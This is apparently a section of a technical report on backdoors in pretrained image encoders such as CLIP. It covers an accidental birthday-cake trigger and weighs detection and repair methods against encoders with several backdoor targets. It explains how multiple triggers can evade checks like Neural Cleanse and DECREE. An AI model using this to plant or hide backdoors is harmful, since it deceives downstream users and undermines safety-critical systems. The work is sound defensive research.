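Huang and colleagues document an apparently accidental backdoor in a publicly released encoder. While looking for unusual pictures in CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, they found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. These made up about 0.03% of the dataset. The researchers suspected that models trained on such data had learned the cake as a trigger.

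An optimisation method recovered trigger patterns from a CLIP model trained on CC3M for the study and from a public OpenCLIP model trained on a related, larger collection. Adding these patterns to ImageNet test pictures gave success rates of 92.38% on the CC3M model and 98.92% on the public one. The two encoders were trained separately but had the same kind of weakness, probably because their training data was similar. This shared weakness is a reason to doubt the independence assumption.

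The case shows that a public encoder can contain a backdoor-like weakness that nobody planted on purpose. The high success rates alone don't prove that the repeated cake pictures caused it, because an optimisation method can sometimes find a pattern that fools a clean model too. A useful control would be to recover patterns for captions that appear only once and compare their size and success with the results for the cake pictures.

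The evidence from the OpenCLIP model doesn't show that anyone has exploited the weakness, or that a product built on the model has failed because of it. It also involves one accidental trigger, so it is not an example of a multi-target encoder in use. In the published attacks on encoders from Google and OpenAI, the researchers altered their own copies, so these are not real-world cases either. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would have to get customers to use the altered file, which is harder if customers download models from official sites and verify them.

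A lack of reported attacks would be only weak evidence of safety. An operator who sees one misread traffic sign has little reason to suspect an encoder that someone else trained. Huang and colleagues found the birthday-cake case because they could examine the training data, which many providers don't publish. A single accidental case is also no basis for estimating how often attackers compromise encoders, so the 1% in the example could be far too high or too low.

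## Tests of detection and repair

A city that has downloaded an encoder can look for backdoors by examining the classifiers it builds, the encoder itself or each picture the cameras send. It can also repair the encoder without first finding a backdoor. Most of the results below come from encoders with one target, and none shows how a defence performs as the number of targets grows. For now, the best way to judge whether a defence would work against several targets is to look at how it operates.

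### Checking the finished classifiers

Neural Cleanse rebuilds a trigger for every class. For "stop sign", it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier answer "stop sign" whatever the picture shows, and then it does the same for each of the other classes. A backdoor gives the search a shortcut, so the pattern for the target class should be much smaller than the rest. If the pattern sizes are $m_1,\dots,m_n$, the score of class $k$ is

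$$\frac{|m_k-\mathrm{median}(m)|}{1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}}$$

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The constant makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations when the sizes follow a normal curve. A classifier counts as backdoored if its smallest pattern scores above 2.

Jia and colleagues ran this check on three classifiers, each built on an encoder with a single target. The scores were 1.940 for traffic signs, 1.340 for house numbers and 1.251 for STL10, so the check missed all three backdoors. The traffic-sign score is close to the threshold, but they report no scores for clean classifiers, so it is unclear whether 1.940 is unusual for that task.

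Several targets could make the check fail even where it detects one. The following pattern sizes are invented, for a task with ten classes:

| Targets | Pattern sizes | Score of the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 90, 92, 95, 98, 100, 103, 105, 108, 110 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 20, 22, 25, 95, 98, 100, 103, 105, 108, 110 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 20, 22, 25, 28, 98, 100, 103, 105, 108, 110 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 20, 22, 25, 28, 30, 100, 103, 105, 108, 110 | 0.76 |

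With one target, the median size is 99 and the typical distance from it is 6.5, so the smallest pattern scores $79/(1.4826\times 6.5)=8.2$. With five, the median falls to 65, between the small patterns and the large ones, and the typical distance rises to 40, so the score drops to $45/(1.4826\times 40)=0.76$. Targets in one task can therefore hide one another, but only when they make up about half of its classes. Three targets among STL10's ten classes would be too few. The check can't work in a task with two classes, such as tumour detection, because both sizes are equally far from their median and always score 0.67.

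If the attacker plants one target in each of three tasks, each classifier has one intended target and the calculation barely changes. It may change slightly because triggers meant for other tasks also affect the house-number classifier. That classifier could have up to three small patterns in all, which the check would still flag in the invented example. With eight triggers spread over eight tasks, the check could miss them. If the triggers landed on digits at random, they would reach 5.7 of the ten on average, enough to hide one another even though the attacker wanted only one target in that task.

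Jia and colleagues also tried MNTD, which learns to recognise backdoored models from examples. They trained detectors on 200 clean and 200 backdoored classifiers, then tested them on 20 new classifiers, half of them built on a backdoored encoder. The detectors were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Jia and colleagues suspect the detectors failed because the attack never interferes with the classifier's own training.

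The remaining test used PatchGuard, which limits how much a small region of the picture can influence the answer, rather than trying to find a backdoor. Attack success fell from more than 98% to 56.34% on traffic signs, 59.89% on house numbers and 46.46% on STL10. PatchGuard can also guarantee a minimum accuracy against any patch up to a given size, but here the guaranteed minimum was zero. All of these tests used single-target encoders, but PatchGuard works the same way whatever the patch is for, so the number of targets should matter little as long as each picture carries one trigger.

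### Checking the encoder itself

An encoder has no classes, so a check on the encoder cannot rebuild one trigger per class. DECREE, a method from 2023, looks instead for a pattern that gives many different pictures nearly the same feature vector. In outline, it searches for a mask $m$, which says where the pattern goes, and a pattern $p$ that together minimise

$$\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1-\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}s\big(f(x_i^{m,p}),\,f(x_j^{m,p})\big)$$

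where $x_i^{m,p}$ is picture $i$ with the pattern added, $s$ is cosine similarity and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search prefers small patterns. The white square would score well, because it collapses all pictures onto the stop-sign features. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, explain that DECREE then judges the encoder by the size of the pattern it has found. This suits small patches. A faint pattern that covers the whole picture, such as TransTroj's, might not stand out by its size.

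This search has no step for finding further triggers after the first. If the encoder responds to a white, a green and a purple square, any one of them raises the similarity almost to its maximum, and adding another only makes the mask larger. Extra targets should make a compromised encoder easier to detect, because the search has more patterns to find, but finding one trigger doesn't reveal the others.

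A team could repeat the search from different random starts. If each run found one of three triggers with equal probability, finding all three would take 5.5 runs on average, and ten runs would still miss at least one about 5% of the time. But one trigger is probably easier to find than the others, so repeated runs would keep finding it. The team could avoid this by penalising patterns whose features resemble those of a cluster it already knows, although the DECREE results discussed here don't include such a test.

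A recovered pattern can also be a poor copy of the real trigger. In *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (2024), Han, Sun and colleagues trained encoders to ignore the patterns DECREE recovered. Each BadEncoder attack had only one target, yet the average success rate across six combinations of encoder and task fell only from 97.67% to 78.10%. In one combination, the rate rose from 91.24% to 98.44%. They agree that DECREE can tell backdoored encoders from clean ones, but consider its patterns too inaccurate for repair.

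Jia and colleagues also adapted MNTD to encoders. The resulting detectors averaged 52% accuracy on three clean and three backdoored encoders, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Six encoders are too few to measure accuracy well, and they acknowledge that more training examples might improve the detectors. The backdoored encoders in their training set each had one trigger, so a defender expecting several would have to train on multi-target examples too.

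### Checking each picture

A filter that examines each incoming image only has to detect a trigger in that image, not every trigger in the encoder.

BackdoorIDS checks a picture for a trigger by gradually covering it up. It divides the picture into 256 patches, masks them in random order and records the feature vector after each step, using the first three quarters of the sequence. In a normal picture, the features change gradually. In a triggered picture, they hardly change while the trigger still works, then jump once enough of it is covered. The method measures how far apart the first five vectors are, multiplies that distance by a constant and uses the result as the radius for grouping the whole sequence. It raises an alarm if it finds more than one group.

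Huang and colleagues report that this detected 95.78% of BadEncoder's triggered pictures but also flagged 17.38% of clean ones. Against BadCLIP, an attack on CLIP, the false-alarm rate was 25.76% with a vision transformer and 28.38% with a ResNet. Raising the constant or using more than five starting vectors reduces false alarms but also lowers the detection rate somewhat. Compression is another problem for a camera system, because detection of BadCLIP on the vision transformer collapsed when JPEG quality fell below 40.

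*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the suspect encoder's features still describe the input image. It adapts an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to produce an image from the encoder's feature vector. If a photograph of a dog carries a trigger for "banana", the generated image should look something like a banana. A separate encoder, DINOv2, then compares the generated image with the original, and a similarity below 0.1 raises an alarm.

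DEFUSE found 93.4% of BadEncoder's triggered pictures, and 84.3% of its alarms were correct. The test set apparently held equal numbers of clean and triggered pictures, since about 50% of ineffective detectors' alarms were correct. If so, DEFUSE raised false alarms on about 17% of clean pictures, as BackdoorIDS did. In a harder test, where only 1% of the pictures were infected and each detector could remove at most 10%, DEFUSE worked well only against a caption-based attack on CLIP. Each encoder DEFUSE was tested on had one target, either "banana" or "lorikeet". With several targets, the drawings might also show an operator what each trigger stands for.

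Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, compare the suspect encoder with other encoders directly. Large encoders trained separately tend to agree on which pictures are alike, so disagreement is a warning sign. Their method sends the same picture to the suspect encoder and to $K$ trusted ones, and a small network translates all the feature vectors into a common space. It then computes

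$$-E=\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h_s,h_k)+\beta$$

where $h_s$ is the suspect's translated vector, $h_k$ is that of trusted encoder $k$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers. Training makes the energy $E$ low when all the vectors come from one picture and high when the suspect's vector comes from another. A second version of the network goes further and estimates what the suspect's features should have been, so the classifier can still give a useful answer.

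Chen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal energy function, the average gap between matched and mismatched vectors is at least as large as the information the encoders share. This supports the approach but doesn't guarantee that it will catch a trigger, because the proof concerns vectors swapped between ordinary pictures, and an attacker's cluster may not resemble those.

*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents CLIPGuard, which searches for the trigger inside the picture. It masks one grid cell at a time and measures how far CLIP's features move. It then outlines the objects in the most sensitive cells, paints over each one and checks whether the picture also becomes less similar to the captions CLIP had ranked highest. Regions that score highly on both measures stay painted over.

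The table shows how three of these defences affected attack success and accuracy on clean pictures. For BackdoorIDS, a clean picture that raises an alarm counts as an error.

| Defence | Attack and test pictures | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorIDS | BadEncoder, house numbers | 99.48% → 4.53% | 79.11% → 65.69% |
| BackdoorIDS | BadCLIP on a vision transformer, ImageNet | 99.99% → 4.12% | 61.39% → 46.92% |
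| Platonic Defense | average of seven attacks, ImageNet | 99.18% → 3.43% | slight rise, to 77.47% |
| CLIPGuard | average of four attacks, STL10 | 98.41% → 3.22% | 90.04% → 83.95% |
| CLIPGuard | average of four attacks, ten ImageNet classes | 98.07% → 4.18% | 58.26% → 54.69% |

The Platonic Defense has the best balance, but it depends on its trusted encoders. In a test with four of them, corrupting SigLIP2 alone raised attack success from zero to 25.7%, while corrupting any one of the other three left it at zero. Corrupting both SigLIP2 and DINOv2 raised it to 70.3%. Encoders trained on similar web pictures may also share an accidental weakness, as the birthday-cake case suggests, and their agreement would then be weak evidence.

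CLIPGuard has the result closest to a test with several targets. In a mode that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy call "All2All" but don't define, average attack success fell from 87.44% to 5.82%. In backdoor research, the name usually means that one trigger changes each class into a different one, so the outcome depends on what the picture shows. This differs from an encoder with a white square for "stop sign" and a green one for "priority sign", where the outcome depends on the trigger.

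Still, all four methods check one picture at a time, so additional triggers elsewhere in the encoder shouldn't affect them much. They could have more trouble when the target class resembles the true class. If the green square turns one round speed-limit sign into another, DEFUSE's drawing may still look like a speed-limit sign, and the Platonic Defense's trusted encoders may show little disagreement. Pictures with two triggers are also a problem. If both triggers produce "stop sign", the label stays the same when either one is painted over, and CLIPGuard could treat both regions as unimportant.

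### Repairing the encoder

A repair that works without finding the triggers could in principle remove all of them together. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, use the fact that the neurons in a layer have no natural order. Swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. Their method, TSC, makes a copy of the suspect encoder and reorders its neurons to differ as much as possible from the original. It then trains a curved path of weights between the two:

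$$\gamma(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_A+2t(1-t)\theta_{AB}+t^2\theta_B$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of the original and the reordered copy, and training adjusts only $\theta_{AB}$. Training uses only clean pictures, so encoders partway along the path still handle those fairly well, but nothing preserves their response to triggers. TSC picks one of these encoders (at $t=0.25$ in the self-supervised tests), reorders its neurons to match the original again, and trains another path between the two to recover lost accuracy. Peng and colleagues run the procedure twice.

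They also prove that reordering raises an upper bound on the loss for triggered pictures. With a higher bound, the loss can rise but doesn't have to, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular backdoor disappears. The evidence that backdoors do disappear comes from the experiments.

Han and colleagues instead start with a new encoder that has random weights. Their method, MIMIC, uses the suspect encoder as a teacher and trains the new encoder on 2,000 clean pictures, or 4% of the pretraining data. The new encoder learns to match the teacher's features, to minimize an ordinary contrastive loss and to attend to the same parts of each picture as the teacher. MIMIC gives more weight to the layers whose output seems to share the most information with the final features.

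Their theoretical argument for this weighting is weak. They prove that the shared information never decreases from one layer to the next, and infer that most of the useful knowledge is in the later layers. But in an ordinary encoder, any layer's output fully determines the final features, so the true amount of shared information is the same at every layer. The differences they measure probably reflect how easily their estimator can extract that information from each layer. The weighting may still help in practice, since removing it raised attack success in their tests.

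Both groups repaired encoders that carried the BadEncoder attack and had learned from CIFAR10, with a separate encoder for each target:

| Task | Repair | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | TSC | 98.79% → 1.68% | 81.12% → 77.57% |
| Traffic signs | MIMIC | 99.09% → 1.36% | 83.37% → 81.33% |
| House numbers | TSC | 98.71% → 10.26% | 63.12% → 64.13% |
| House numbers | MIMIC | 99.02% → 12.31% | 68.71% → 75.32% |
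| STL10 | TSC | 99.65% → 4.44% | 76.74% → 71.11% |
| STL10 | MIMIC | 99.73% → 8.86% | 75.98% → 72.22% |

The remaining attack success on house numbers is less serious than it looks, because a clean encoder's baseline there can be far higher than 12%. Han and colleagues state that MIMIC does not reduce accuracy, and their average over six combinations did rise slightly, from 76.30% to 76.77%. But that gain came entirely from house numbers, where accuracy rose by about seven points with both encoders. The other four combinations lost between 2.0 and 3.8 points.

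Peng and colleagues also used TSC to repair a CLIP encoder whose only backdoor targeted "truck". CLIP's training data isn't public, so they used about 120,000 captioned photographs from COCO, and they conclude that TSC still defends well. They tested the encoder on several tasks, adding truck pictures to those that had no truck class, but all of these tests involved the same backdoor.

A provider can also defend an encoder during pretraining. In the CorruptEncoder experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that localized cropping made their poisoning attack much less effective but also made the encoder less useful. Because this cropping rarely separates a trigger from its target object, it should weaken several poisoned triggers at once. It does not protect against someone who edits the weights afterwards. Zhang and colleagues also tested distillation into a new encoder, which suppressed the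 backdoor but required a substantial set of clean pretraining images.

### Whether removing one backdoor removes the others

Whether a repair removes every backdoor probably depends on whether it targets a particular trigger. Training an encoder to ignore the white square does not directly train it to ignore the green one. Both backdoors could still disappear together, as the German and French backdoors did in the language-model experiments by Bouger and colleagues, but a team can't rely on this.

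TSC and MIMIC don't need to know any trigger, so they should act on all of them, though not necessarily equally. Peng and colleagues compared TSC with an older repair, MCR, which also trains a path between two sets of weights but doesn't reorder the neurons first. MCR reduced attack success to 7.92% on STL10 and 0.54% on traffic signs, but only to 65.58% on house numbers. Each result came from a separate encoder with one target. If one encoder carried all three targets, the same repair might remove two of the backdoors and leave the third working.

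A repair can also pass on a backdoor whose trigger never appears in its training pictures. When Han and colleagues trained MIMIC's new encoder only to match the old one's features and pass the contrastive test, the attack still succeeded 69.04% of the time, even though the new encoder had started from random weights and learned from clean pictures.

A direct test would measure the success rate for each target in a three-target encoder before and after each repair, along with a clean baseline for each target. An average would not be enough, since an average of 8% could mean that one backdoor still works 24% of the time. For a repair aimed at one trigger, the test would also need a control run of the same training without that trigger, to account for ordinary forgetting.

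### What to check once and what to check in every system

The team that distributes the encoder can do much of the testing and repair for everyone who uses it. It can verify that the file matches the one the original provider published, which rules out tampering by a third party but not by the provider. It can also run a DECREE search many times and reject the whole file if it finds even one suspicious pattern, since other triggers may remain undetected. If it has no replacement, it can repair the encoder, search again and distribute only the repaired version.

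The same team can also run the picture filter. BackdoorIDS, DEFUSE and the Platonic Defense examine features rather than a classifier's answers, so one filter beside the shared encoder can protect every department that uses its output. Its false alarms would also affect all of them. A filter that rejects 17% of clean pictures might be acceptable for counting animals in a park but useless for reading traffic signs.

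Each department still has to test its own classifier, because the central team doesn't know the department's classes or how it trained its layers. A repair changes the encoder's features, so the department should retrain those layers and measure accuracy again. TSC lowered the STL10 classifier's accuracy by 5.6 points but slightly raised the house-number classifier's, and a central test on one task would not have predicted both results. If the central team has recovered any trigger patterns, the department should add them to its own test pictures and record every answer the classifier gives.

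A department that fine-tunes its copy no longer has the encoder the central team checked. It should repeat the tests on that copy, even though fine-tuning often weakens a backdoor. It also loses the benefit of the shared filter unless its pictures still pass through the original encoder. Where a wrong answer could injure someone, the department can run a second classifier on an encoder from an unrelated provider and have a person review any disagreements.
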